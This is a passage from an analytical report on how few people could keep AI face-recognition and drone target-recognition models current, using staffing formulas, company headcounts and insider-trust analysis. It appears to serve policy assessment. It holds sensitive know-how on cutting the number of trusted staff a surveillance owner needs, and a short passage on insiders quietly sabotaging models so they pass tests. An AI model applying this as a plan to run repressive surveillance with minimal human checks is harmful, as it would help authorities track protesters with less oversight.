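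Drones are harder to update. CSIS explains that their software often runs on a separate module with a small chip, and engineers have to shrink the model and convert it for that chip. This work resembles the serving-code tasks, where OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time. But the army can reuse a working conversion program until the hardware changes, so the low success rate matters mainly when it buys a new chip. Since most attack drones fly only once, the army can also install the latest model on new drones at the workshop instead of updating old ones.

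Keeping the computers running is partly physical work. Software can restart a crashed program or move a job to another machine, but somebody has to replace failed disks. This is a small job for a retraining team with a few racks of servers, but maintaining the cameras is a much bigger one. If Hong Kong reaches its planned 60,000 cameras and each lasts ten years, technicians will have to replace about 16 a day. They will need some electrical training but no knowledge of machine learning.

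### Do clever opponents keep people necessary?

Whitworth argued in 2024 that people would go on training the models. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, he expected others to say that models would soon train themselves, and replied that "very clever adversaries" would confuse both the training data and the models. He trusted analysts with ten to forty years of experience to notice the confusion quickly and have the model corrected. He also said that the Pentagon was nowhere near automating the verification of detections. He had some interest in making this argument because he led an agency full of such analysts, but it still deserves an answer.

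The evidence since then supports only part of it. The veteran's eye is not always better than the software. Ukrainian developers and officials told CSIS that AI can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive people. The same study reports that recognition models constantly need new battlefield data because the enemy keeps refining its tricks. Both findings can hold if software does well against tricks in its training data and badly against others. In that case, someone has to work out that a trick is new, and METR's results suggest that AI is weakest at that kind of open-ended work.

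Experienced people haven't clearly beaten the adversaries either. Ukraine has reported the same 70% detection rate for over a year, with plenty of human expertise available. Often neither a person nor a model can identify a good decoy from a picture alone, and both need outside information, such as an infrared image or a report from a soldier nearby. An analyst's advantage may lie partly in knowing whom to call, and an AI agent with access to the same reports could reduce that advantage. A direct test would show veterans and a current AI system the same footage of decoys that neither had seen before, but no such trial appears to be public.

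Whitworth's argument therefore supports keeping a few experienced people to investigate odd cases, but is a poor reason to keep a large workforce drawing boxes around ordinary trucks. It applies much less to a city, where the people trying to avoid the cameras are mostly individuals with masks and hats rather than an army with a budget for deception.

### How much of each step software can do

Nobody has published measurements of the automated share of a whole retraining cycle, so the ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They compare the staff hours of an owner with late-2026 AI agents and well-organised data to those of a team that labels, codes and checks everything by hand. The low end of each range applies to a new kind of sensor or a resourceful enemy, and the high end to a routine update.

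| Step | What a person still does | Automated share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing failure | Reviews random samples, follows up reports from users | 50–80% | Medium |
| Collecting examples | Arranges access to new sources, looks for gaps | 80–95% | Medium |
| Labelling faces from state records | Sorts out conflicting identities | 90–99% | Medium |
| Labelling familiar objects | Checks samples, labels unclear cases | 70–95% | Medium |
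| Labelling new or disguised objects | Works out what the object is, writes the rule for it | 10–50% | Low |
| Training | Fixes unusual failures, changes the design | 60–90% | Medium |
| Testing | Chooses test images, confirms the true answers, runs field trials | 40–70% | Low |
| Approving release | Reads the results and decides | 0–50%, or 100% if the owner drops human approval | Low |
| Distributing to online devices | Handles failed updates | 80–95% | Medium |
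| Distributing to drones | Adapts the model to new chips, installs it by hand | 30–80% | Low |
| Keeping computers running | Replaces broken hardware | 30–60% | Low |

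## How many people existing systems take

To turn these automated shares into a team size, we need to know how many people do the work today. Companies and armies rarely publish how many people retrain their models, but they do publish other counts, such as total staff or number of suppliers. The staff counts range from about a dozen people to nearly 60,000, largely because they cover different kinds of work. The most useful count is from Clearview AI, the American face-recognition company, which had 12 engineers in 2022.

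### Clearview's 12 engineers

Clearview copies photographs of faces from public web pages. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. In February 2022 the company had nearly 50 staff, including 12 engineers, and planned to hire five more engineers that year, according to Dave and Dastin's *Exclusive-Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (2022). The figures come from an interview with Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive.

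Clearview claimed 3,100 customers at the time, or about 260 for each of its 12 engineers. Ton-That said many customers were only trying out the service, so the figure overstates how widely police used it. But even a few hundred regular customers would be a lot for a team that size.

The design of the service helps to explain the small number. Every customer uses the same model, so a new police force needs an account but no new engineering. The software shows up to 120 similar images for each search, and the customer decides whether any of them is the right person, according to the British First-tier Tribunal's ruling in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). Clearview also has no street cameras to repair, because police use the service after an event and not in real time, as Ton-That (2023) told US senators in *AI Insight Forum*.

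Software also saved labour in training. Clearview trained its model on 70 million online photographs and used a program to add masks, glasses and other distortions to them. This reduced the need to find and label real pictures of people in masks.

The 12 engineers cannot all have been working on the face-matching model, and the number who retrained it was probably well below 12. Dave and Dastin mention a head of research who wrote some of the algorithms, but also one person who ran cybersecurity and another who oversaw the collection of photographs. The team had also built two new database technologies, which helped to cut the cost of processing each face by 95% from 2018.

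Clearview's collection grew from over 10 billion photographs in early 2022 to 60 billion in early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. The evidence on its later staff numbers is weak. Latka, a company-data website, lists 30 employees for January 2025, but it takes the number from LinkedIn, where some employees of such a controversial company may not name their employer. Still, the staff is very unlikely to have grown sixfold to 300 without anyone noticing, so the number of engineers seems to depend little on the number of photographs. The service also kept attracting powerful customers, such as the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, which signed a $9.2 million contract for it in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial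 recognition technology* (2025).

Clearview's lawyer gave an even smaller number in a letter to Congress, writing that only three employees had the highest level of access to the image database (Ekeland, 2020). Engineers can do a lot of work on a model without that access, so the number doesn't show how many people maintain the system.

### PimEyes, Hikvision and SenseTime

PimEyes is a face-search website that anyone can pay to use. Its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the German outlet netzpolitik.org that its core team had up to 20 people, and also mentioned a group of ten who ask other websites to take down customers' pictures (*The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, 2022). In 2025 he spoke of a 12-member team, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces*. The lower figure may reflect better software, job cuts or a different way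 of counting.

Two companies with about a dozen technical people each are better evidence than one, but PimEyes is less comparable to a police system. Gobronidze said in 2025 that the site compares general features of photographs, such as shapes and colours, and doesn't use biometric matching. He had a legal reason to say so, because European privacy law restricts the use of biometric data, but if he is right, PimEyes needs less accurate models than a police force does.

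Gobronidze also said the previous owners had expected the site to make money without extra work, and he complained about the mess he had to fix. He had an interest in making his own work look good. But if his account is roughly accurate, a face-search engine stayed in business for a time under owners who put little effort into it. This fits the evidence that face matchers become outdated slowly.

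Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, had 59,689 employees at the end of 2024, about 1,200 times Clearview's staff in 2022, according to Stock Analysis' *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd. (SHE:002415)* (2026). But the two companies do very different work. Hikvision makes and sells hardware around the world, and Morningstar's *Hangzhou Hik-Vision Digital Technology Co Ltd* also lists industrial robots, car electronics and medical systems among its products. In 2024 its overseas and newer businesses brought in more revenue than its main business in China for the first time, according to Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Even if Hikvision made every Chinese police camera, we could infer almost nothing from its headcount about how many people keep the cameras' models current.

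Changes in a company's headcount can also mislead. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that became known for face recognition, shrank from 6,113 employees at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *SenseTime Group Inc. (HKG:0020)* (2026). Some of its units left the group during those years, and most of its revenue now comes from generative AI, so the drop doesn't show that AI replaced 60% of the people who maintain face recognition.

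### Twenty soldiers instead of 2,000

The best-known military staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US unit that selected urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reports that the corps matched this unit's performance with about 20 people using the Maven Smart System.

Those 20 people use the software but don't build or retrain its models, so their role is closer to that of the Hong Kong officers who run face searches. They look at images in which the software has marked possible targets, choose some and pass their choices on for approval. The figure is good evidence that software can replace people who search through images, but it doesn't show how large a retraining team would be.

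The comparison is also imperfect because the corps achieved its result in a series of exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 unit worked against a real enemy. Some of the 2,000 people in that unit may have done jobs that an exercise doesn't need.

Many more people worked on the software itself. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some of her interviewees put the number as high as 70. If each of the 21 companies had assigned ten people, those workers would have outnumbered the targeting team by more than ten to one. A contractor called ECS Federal recruited and coordinated the other companies. MORSE set up continuous testing. Palantir supplied the main user interface and sent engineers to work alongside the soldiers, including on deployments abroad.

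But 21 companies is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to keep the models current. Companies joined and left over the years, so they weren't all working at once. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task, including image recognition, to see which did it best. Other companies worked on cloud computing or on the software that passes a request up the chain of command. An army that only wanted to keep a finished version accurate could do without many of these companies.

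### The Navy's suppliers and Ukraine's volunteers

Project AMMO, which cut the time the US Navy takes to update its mine-recognition models from months to days, divided the work more clearly. According to Verdict, five companies each supplied one part of the tools for tracking, changing and redeploying models, and the Navy's own machine-learning developers worked with those tools. The companies won their first agreements in 2022 and had their parts running by April 2024. Much of the effort therefore went into building tools that benefit each later update.

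When the tools were ready, the Navy kept the suppliers on under production contracts. Some of their staff presumably fix faults and adapt the tools to new hardware. Neither the Navy nor the companies appear to have published how many people this takes. A count of the Navy's developers alone would be too low, and the total staff of the five companies would be far too high, because the companies also serve other customers.

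The Avengers team in Ukraine began as volunteers. In 2022 no commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage, so they trained their own models. Ukraine's defence ministry didn't have enough people for the labelling, so other volunteers and private companies did part of it, according to CSIS. Vetted outside developers now also train models on selected parts of the dataset.

There seems to be no public headcount for the Avengers team, and a count of the ministry's employees would leave out much of the labour. The volunteers' early success suggests that a motivated group can build a useful system without a large state organisation. But they were defending their country against an invasion. A ruler who wanted to track protesters would probably find fewer people willing to label images for free, and would have to pay labellers or use software.

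### The people outside the count

The counts differ most in whom they leave out.

| Organisation | Published count | Whom it includes | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2022 | 12 engineers | Technical staff, including security and data collection | Image contractors, cloud providers' staff, police who judge the matches |
| PimEyes, 2025 | 12 people | The company's team, with no breakdown by job | Outside consultants |
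| Hikvision, 2024 | 59,689 people | All employees, in every line of business | Police who use the cameras |
| 18th Airborne Corps | About 20 people | Soldiers who choose targets | Everyone who builds or retrains the models |
| Maven Smart System, 2018–2023 | 21 companies, perhaps 70 | Suppliers of any part of the software | Government staff who ran the programme |
| Project AMMO, 2022–2024 | 5 companies | Suppliers of tools | The Navy's own model developers |
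| Avengers | None | – | – |

All of these systems depend on work by people outside the organisation that owns them. An assessor needs to count these people in the residual team only if the next retraining cycle would fail without their continued work.

Open research greatly reduces the number of people needed to build a system but adds nobody to the team that maintains it, because researchers who publish their methods don't have to do anything more. Ton-That began around 2015 by reading papers from Google, Facebook and universities and reproducing their results. Ukrainian engineers likewise build on free vision models and software. This saved them years of work, and nobody can take back a downloaded model.

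Chip makers are needed to supply new computers, but not to keep existing ones running. The German company Quantum Systems fits its Vector reconnaissance drones with small Nvidia computers, according to CSIS. An army that loses drones every day needs a constant supply of replacements. Ukraine has had trouble getting them because China banned the sale of important drone and electronic parts to it. A city with a few racks of servers can go much longer between purchases.

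Clearview depends on cloud providers, whose staff have to work every day. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview ran its servers on another company's computing platform in Virginia and kept its photographs in a cloud store run by an outside provider. Clearview's 50 staff don't include the technicians who replace broken disks at these companies. Clearview may need only a few minutes of each technician's day, because they serve many other customers too. A regime that didn't trust a foreign provider would have to employ its own full-time technicians, and enough of them to cover nights and holidays, even if they had little to do.

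Contractors may do part of the retraining cycle. Clearview buys some of its images from companies that collect them from particular websites. The sound-recognition models in Zvook, Ukraine's network of microphones, came from Respeecher, a startup that had made artificial voices for Hollywood. If a new type of drone appears and only Respeecher's engineers can retrain the model, they count as part of the residual team even though another company pays them.

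### Building a system and keeping it current

If a company did all its own work, its headcount would be an upper limit on the number of people needed to keep its models current. The number needed would usually be far lower. About three quarters of Clearview's staff in 2022 were not engineers, and some of the engineers' work went into new features, such as tools to clean up blurry photographs. PimEyes' 12 people spent much of their effort on a new video search. A ruler doesn't need such features, which companies add to attract customers and keep up with competitors.

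Even this upper limit can be too low, because companies also rely on outsiders. A firm with five employees could depend on 20 contractors to label its images. An assessor should therefore add the outsiders who take part in each cycle and subtract the employees who don't.

Building a system can take fewer people than running it. Ton-That wrote Clearview's original code, and Terence Liu, later the head of research, helped him improve the prototype. The team grew later, when the company had to handle billions of photographs, keep out hackers and serve thousands of users. A small group using published research could therefore build a basic face matcher, but might struggle to run it reliably for a whole country.

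A team that can maintain a system may be too small to redesign it. Three people might retrain the same drone model every week for a year, then be unable to cope when the army switches to a new kind of sensor. The owner could bring in outside help for the redesign, if any is available. Anyone estimating the size of the residual team should therefore state how much change it must handle.

Most of these figures also date from before AI agents could do much of an engineer's work. Clearview had 12 engineers in early 2022, and a company starting today could probably do the same work with fewer. Twelve is therefore a reasonable, though probably high, starting estimate of the engineers needed for a city's face recognition, but it doesn't include the technicians who maintain cameras and servers. There is no comparable published figure for drones, so an estimate has to start from the tasks and the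 hours they take.

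## A worked estimate of the smallest team

A residual team has to be large enough to do the work and large enough that somebody is available whenever something breaks. Its size is therefore the larger of two numbers:

*N* = max(*C*, *U* × *H* / *W*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *C* is the coverage floor, *U* is the number of updates a week, *H* is the human hours left in each update after automation, and *W* is the hours each person works a week. Each step adds to *H* the hours it would take by hand, multiplied by the share of the step that isn't automated. The formula uses the larger number rather than the sum because someone on a night shift can label images while waiting for an alarm.

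Businesses had long divided workload by working time before health services began doing so in the late 1990s, according to WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*. McQuide, Kolehmainen-Aitken and Forster (2013), in *Applying the workload indicators of staffing need (WISN) method in Namibia*, used the method to calculate how many nurses each public clinic needed. The results ranged from less than one to over 17. They also found that the WHO's software didn't adjust for duties that somebody has to cover 24 hours a day. The coverage floor makes that adjustment, which matters most when the workload is small.

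### Twenty updates a week

The inputs in this example are invented, but they draw on published sources. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists five kinds of target in the Avengers data. If an army kept separate models for each kind of target, for day and night, and for short and long range, it would have 20 models. Updating each one weekly would mean 20 updates a week. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* supports separating day from night, because tracking in daylight and tracking at night with a thermal camera each need their own training and testing.

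Suppose each update takes 120 hours by hand, 80 of them spent on labelling. That share seems reasonable, since another developer told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, is always the slowest and most expensive part of the work. According to *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), drawing a box around an object can take as little as seven seconds. At that speed, 80 hours would produce about 41,000 boxes. At a minute per object, which is more realistic for a half-hidden vehicle, the same hours would produce 4,800.

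The table shows the human hours left in each step, with the automated share in brackets. People work 35 hours a week.

| Step | By hand | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 80 | 8 (90%) | 0.8 (99%) |
| Training | 15 | 1.5 (90%) | 0.15 (99%) |
| Testing | 15 | 6 (60%) | 1.5 (90%) |
| Release | 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 (80%) |
| Hours per update | 120 | 20.5 | 4.45 |
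| Hours per week | 2,400 | 410 | 89 |
| People needed for the workload | 69 | 12 | 3 |

The partly automated team is plausible with late-2026 software, as long as the enemy hasn't changed much. The almost fully automated team is a guess about the future, because the automated shares of labelling, training and testing are all higher than current evidence supports.

The 99% for labelling is the closest to being real. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) used software to find objects in photographs, then copied a small number of human labels to similar-looking objects. A detector trained on the result scored 40.5% on a standard accuracy measure, against 40.9% for one trained on fully manual labels, and its labelling cost was 1% as high. But the photographs showed everyday things,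 many of which the software could already recognise from a written name, and no such software will recognise a decoy that the enemy built last week.

People can struggle with unfamiliar objects too. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that in Meta's project to build a newer outlining model, annotators could reject a label if they were still unsure after some research, for example with closely related animal species.

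Labour saved among a model's users doesn't belong in this calculation, just as the 20 soldiers who use Maven don't. That excludes the 99% saving that CSIS reports for some military functions, and the US Navy's need for ten fewer sailors on mine-hunting missions, reported in gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*.

### The least automated step limits the saving

In the team that works by hand, testing and release take 25 of the 120 hours, or about a fifth. In the partly automated team, they take 11 of the remaining 20.5 hours, or more than half. If software then took over all the labelling and training, the team would still need seven people.

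If release stays at 50% automated, each update needs at least five human hours, however good the software for the other steps becomes. That minimum is a twenty-fourth of the original workload, or three people in this example. An owner who gave up human approval of releases could manage with fewer. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the part of a program you can't speed up limits how fast the whole program can run.

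However, the least automated step is not always the best one to improve. Raising the automated share of labelling from 90% to 99% saves 7.2 hours per update, while raising the automated share of release work from 50% to 80% saves only three, because labelling takes many more hours to begin with.

### The coverage floor

A week has 168 hours. If one seat must be staffed at all times and each person works 35 hours a week, the owner needs 168 / 35 = 4.8 people, so five. The almost fully automated team has only enough work for three, so coverage rather than workload determines its size. Better software would not reduce this number unless it removed the need for someone to be there.

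Five is also slightly optimistic, because people take holidays, fall ill and go on courses. Prisons have measured this carefully because they staff many posts day and night. Virginia's prison department had been assuming 5.19 full-time staff per round-the-clock post, but CGL Companies' *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024) put the figure at 6.30, or about 27 hours on post per person per week. Long training and many new recruits raised the figure, so an engineering team with high turnover could have the same problem. The department had also filled only 84% of its security jobs on average over the past decade. At that rate, an owner would need to create six jobs to have five people.

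Engineers usually cover nights on call rather than at a desk, which means they can sleep at home but have to respond quickly if an alarm goes off. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. It recommends at least eight engineers for a team at a single site, because two people are on call at any time and nobody should spend more than a quarter of their time on call. With only one person on call at a time, the minimum would be four.

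The coverage floor therefore depends a lot on how long the owner is willing to let a fault wait:

- Two engineers on call at all times takes eight people.
- One staffed seat takes five to seven.
- One engineer on call takes four.
- If faults can wait until morning, two or three people may be enough to cover holidays and illness.

Software can move an owner down this list. If an AI agent watches the system at night and wakes somebody only when it can't fix a problem, the owner no longer needs a staffed seat. If the agent can also restore the previous version of a model by itself, many faults can wait until morning. Shankar and Garcia (2024) interviewed 18 engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and some of them already kept fallback models for when the main one failed.

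All these numbers are for a team in which anyone can do any of the jobs. If only one person can convert models for the drone's chip and only one can design a field test, the owner needs a stand-in for each of them. With four specialised jobs and a stand-in for each, the team would need eight people even if there were hardly any work.

### How much the answer moves

The table below changes one input at a time, starting from the partly automated team of 12.

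| Change | Hours per week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling is 80% automated instead of 90% | 570 | 17 |
| Testing is 50% automated instead of 60% | 440 | 13 |
| 10 updates a week instead of 20 | 205 | 6 |
| 40 updates a week instead of 20 | 820 | 24 |
| People spend half their time improving the tools | 410 | 24 |

The labelling share matters far more than the testing share. Each percentage point of labelling changes the workload by 16 hours a week, or nearly half a person. Estimating the labelling share at 90% when it is 80% would leave the team five people short.

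Time spent improving the tools is easy to leave out of the estimate. Google has its reliability engineers spend at least half their time on engineering projects, largely to automate more of their own work. Without that requirement, a ruler could get by with 12 people instead of 24, at least for a while. But a team that only runs retraining cycles has no time to automate more of its work, so it will probably stay the same size unless outsiders improve its tools.

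Some work also doesn't depend on the number of updates. The engineers in Shankar and Garcia found from experience that automatic retraining needs constant monitoring of the data, because a model retrained on bad data will make unreliable predictions from then on. If monitoring took 40 hours a week, the workload of the almost fully automated team would rise from three people to four, still below the coverage floor of five.

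### A city's face matcher

A city's face-recognition system would need a much smaller team because it needs few updates. Suppose the city updates its model once a month and each update takes the same 120 hours by hand. That is 1,440 hours a year, or about 28 a week, so one person could do it all without automation. With the partly automated shares, the work would take less than five hours a week.

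The 120-hour estimate could be badly wrong for a face matcher without changing the team size much. If each update took ten times as long, the partly automated workload would be about 47 hours a week, which would still need only two people.

The need for staff coverage therefore determines the size of a city's team. Hong Kong's police would presumably want their cameras to work all night, but a technician can restart a server or restore last month's model without a machine-learning engineer. Since a face matcher can go for years without retraining, that work can nearly always wait until the next working day. Two or three engineers might be enough, and the city would need more than one because people get ill or leave.

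This leaves out the technicians who look after the cameras and servers, many of whom would have to work shifts.

### When an opponent changes everything at once

The example so far has assumed ordinary weeks. Suppose instead that the enemy repaints and re-covers nearly all its equipment within a few days, so that all 20 models start failing together. Software no longer recognises most of the equipment, so the automated share of labelling drops to 20%.

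Each update now needs 64 hours of human labelling. To finish the week's updates on time, the partly automated team would have to grow from 12 people to 44, and the almost fully automated team from three to 39. The increase is proportionally much larger for the almost fully automated team because its ordinary workload is so small and the extra labelling is the same for both.

A team of only the five people needed for coverage could work a total of 175 hours a week. One round of updates would take 1,353 hours, so they would need nearly eight weeks to finish it. In the earlier illustration, a drone system's recognition fell below half in a little over three weeks, so this team would finish far too late. The 12-person team would need between three and four weeks, which is roughly when the models would stop being useful.

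A team sized for the average week would still have some out-of-date models most of the time. Suppose the enemy makes a change like this once every ten weeks. The almost fully automated team's workload would then average about 215 hours a week, which suggests a team of seven. Those seven people would need about eight weeks to clear the backlog, and two weeks later the enemy would change everything again.

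The real need is probably lower than 39 or 44. A sensible team would fix the models for the most dangerous targets first, and could often reuse the same new labels for several models. People can also work 60-hour weeks for a month if they have to. Most of the extra work is labelling, so the owner could bring in soldiers who can recognise the vehicles to draw boxes. Google similarly lends an experienced engineer to an overloaded team, but an owner with just one small team has no other team to borrow from.

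Face recognition had a shock of this kind in 2020, when people worldwide started wearing masks. NIST tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with masks drawn on them, and even the best had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* describes how error rates had fallen by only about a quarter on average by December. But NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* reports that some developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten, and that the best algorithms had error rates between 2.4% and 5%.

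More labellers wouldn't have helped the slower developers much, because they could already make labelled examples by drawing masks onto photographs of people whose names they knew. The gap between the average and the best suggests that skill mattered more, though some developers may not have been trying to handle masks at all. These tests also compared one photograph with another, which is easier than picking a masked stranger out of a crowd. A city preparing for a sudden change may therefore need one or two very good researchers available, or a supplier who employs them.

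Rare failures are another reason to have more people than an ordinary week requires. Google finds that one incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing it up, so an engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift. It also warns that engineers who seldom have to fix anything lose touch with how the system works, and discover what they have forgotten only when it fails. Google runs regular drills to prevent this. A team of three that spends its weeks approving the work of AI agents would have the same problem, and drills would take up some of the time that automation had saved.

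### A range, and how to narrow it

An army with 20 drone models would need a team of 8 to 28 people if automation handled the shares judged plausible for familiar objects. This estimate assumes that approving a model and distributing it each take half of the release time. After a sudden change, the army would also need a few dozen temporary labellers. If nearly everything became automated, the permanent team could shrink to between 4 and 8 people, depending on the coverage the owner wanted.

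A reasonable estimate is that 3 to 12 engineers could keep a city's face matcher current. The low end allows for absences, and the high end is based on Clearview's 12 engineers. They did much more than retrain a model, so the true number is probably nearer the low end.

The partly automated drone team also came out at 12, but this is a coincidence. It does different work from Clearview's team, and a different number of updates would have changed the estimate to 6 or 24.

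An assessor with access to an owner's records could narrow these ranges quickly. The most useful record would be the human hours spent on each step of each update, including checking and redoing the software's work. The assessor should separately examine the weeks after the enemy changed something, because an average would hide them. The number of updates matters almost as much, but only those that improved accuracy on new footage should count, since a team can also retrain out of habit.

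For the coverage floor, the alarm log would show how often somebody had to act at night and what would have happened if they had waited until morning. Holiday records would also help, because if updates stop whenever one particular engineer is away, the team is too small even if it meets the formula's minimum.

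## Who would have to be trusted, and how much vetting that takes

The estimates so far count everyone whose work the system needs. The owner has to trust only some of them, because many could do little harm even if they hated the government. In the drone example, the owner would have to trust about seven of the 12 people highly. The other five label images, and the owner would need to trust them much less.

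### Who could do what

An untrustworthy worker might leak secrets, stop the system or quietly make it worse. How much trust a job requires depends on which of these the worker could do and whether colleagues would notice in time. The table gives rough judgements for the main jobs.

| Job | Leak | Stop | Quietly degrade | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ordinary images | Only the tasks they see | No | Barely | Yes, if several people label the same image |
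| Labelling secret images | Yes | No | A little | Bad labels usually, leaks perhaps not |
| Repairing cameras | Where the cameras are | A few cameras at a time | A few cameras at a time | Yes, the picture gets worse |
| Choosing training data and writing labelling rules | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Training models | Yes | Yes, if nobody else can do it | Yes | Only if the tests cover the fault |
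| Keeping the test images | Yes | Can hold back updates | Can let faults through | Only if somebody else also tests |
| Approving releases | Some | Can hold back updates | Can let faults through | Delays at once, faults perhaps not |
| Administering the servers | Nearly everything | Yes, at once | Yes | Stoppages at once, copying only if somebody else reads the logs |

Quiet degradation is the hardest of these to guard against. Someone with access to the training data or to releases can alter a model so that it passes the usual tests but fails in a situation nobody thought to test. If someone later finds the fault, it may look like an honest mistake or ordinary drift.

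Most of the jobs that need little trust are in labelling, where automation also saves the most hours. In the drone example, when people do everything by hand, the work other than labelling takes 800 of the 2,400 hours a week, enough for 23 people. It takes 250 of 410 hours in the partly automated team, or about seven people, and 73 of 89 hours in the almost fully automated team. As automation advances, the owner has to trust fewer people, but their share of the work rises from a third to over four fifths.

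If the enemy's equipment changed suddenly, the partly automated team would need 44 people, but the owner would still have to trust only about seven of them, because all the extra work is labelling.

It is hard to limit each person's access in a very small team. An owner with 12 people can give one person the training data, another the test images and a third the final approval, so that nobody can push through a bad model alone. A city with three engineers needs each of them to cover for the others during holidays and illness. Each will then probably have access to nearly everything, and the city has to trust all three completely.

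### Labellers in India and Virginia

NtechLab and Tevian, which supply face recognition software to Moscow's surveillance system, hardly had to trust the workers who labelled their data. The EU sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for contributing to the repression of protesters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* traced work for them to Toloka, a gig-work platform that belonged to the Dutch arm of the Russian technology company Yandex, and found workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh who had done such tasks. Some tasks on the platform involved drawing boxes around human bodies or watching short clips and recording what the person was doing. Others involved submitting pictures of the workers' own faces, and one offered $0.50 for five photographs.

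The workers learned little about what the tasks were for. They could often see which company had requested them, but the name was little help if they had never heard of the company. One worker in India, whom the reporters call Santosh, was concerned to learn that his work for NtechLab might have contributed to political surveillance.

It probably wouldn't have made much difference to NtechLab if he had known from the start. If he had refused, somebody else could have taken the task, and if he had drawn the boxes badly, his labels would have been a tiny part of the data. The workers' ignorance makes objections less likely, but the main reason the companies didn't need to trust them is that each worker had so little power.

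The workers did leak a little. Someone uploaded two screen recordings of a task to YouTube in September 2023, and a worker posted a screenshot of a Tevian task on Facebook that December. These posts helped the reporters argue that work for the companies had continued after the sanctions. Toloka replied that the two companies had a contract only with its Russian subsidiary, and that the amount of work during a handover to a new Russian platform was immaterial. The leaks were awkward for Toloka but would have done little to help a protester avoid a camera.

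The American company Enabled Intelligence is much more careful about its labellers. In 2025 it won Sequoia, the large labelling contract from the US geospatial agency NGA. It does all its labelling in-house and sends none abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Its job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* requires US citizenship and eligibility for a top-secret clearance.

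However, not all of Enabled Intelligence's labellers have a clearance. In another job listing, the company offers $20 an hour to labellers without one and $24 to those with one, a difference of $8,000 over a 2,000-hour year. It labels unclassified, sensitive and classified data, so it can presumably give the unclassified images to people who are still waiting for clearance. Some American projects don't allow this. In its security terms for a different project, NGA (2025) requires every contractor to have a current top-secret clearance and to join a continuous vetting programme, in which checks carry on after hiring.

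The contrast between the two companies' labellers has more to do with secrecy than sabotage. Satellite images can show labellers what a spy agency can see, but they would learn almost nothing about Moscow's cameras from a stranger's selfie. Because a face matcher is trained on faces in general, its owner can keep the watchlist from the labellers, who might otherwise warn the people on it.

### Ukraine's data rooms

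Ukraine lets outsiders train models on secret footage without giving them a copy. Companies on the Avengers platform, whether Ukrainian or British, bring their models to the data and can't download it. In March 2026 the government adopted Resolution 310, which forbids any direct access that would let a company extract, copy or transfer the defence ministry's data, according to the law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026).

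The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine mostly vets companies, and its listed criteria do not include a background check on each engineer. It checks that an applicant's owners and managers have no ties to Russia, and that the applicant owns no business there, is not under sanctions and does not operate in occupied territory. It reviews each proposal within 30 days. An agreement then covers confidentiality, monitoring, subcontractors and liability for breaches.

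A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, holds ordinary and thermal images of targets in the air, such as Shahed drones. Developers must complete a security procedure to get access (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). In January 2026 only Ukrainian companies could use it, mainly because the data is sensitive (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Over 100 companies now have access (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Assuming five users per company, the ministry would have to trust about 500 people with its data if it gave them copies instead of access through the platform.

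A data room protects well against theft in bulk, and it lets the ministry cut off a company that breaks the rules. It offers less protection in other ways:

- A company presumably has to take its finished model away to use it in its drones, and the model contains some of what it learned from the data.
- A company can still deliver a bad model, through carelessness or on purpose, so the army has to test it.
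- People can remember or describe anything they see on a screen.
- The people who run the room may still be able to copy or change everything in it.

The last of these matters most for the size of a trusted team. A data room greatly reduces the trust the ministry must place in hundreds of outside engineers, but it increases the damage a few administrators could do. The Brave1 Dataroom also runs on software from the American company Palantir, so the ministry has to trust a foreign supplier to some extent.

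The rooms may not hold all the useful footage. *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

### The NSA's plan to cut its administrators

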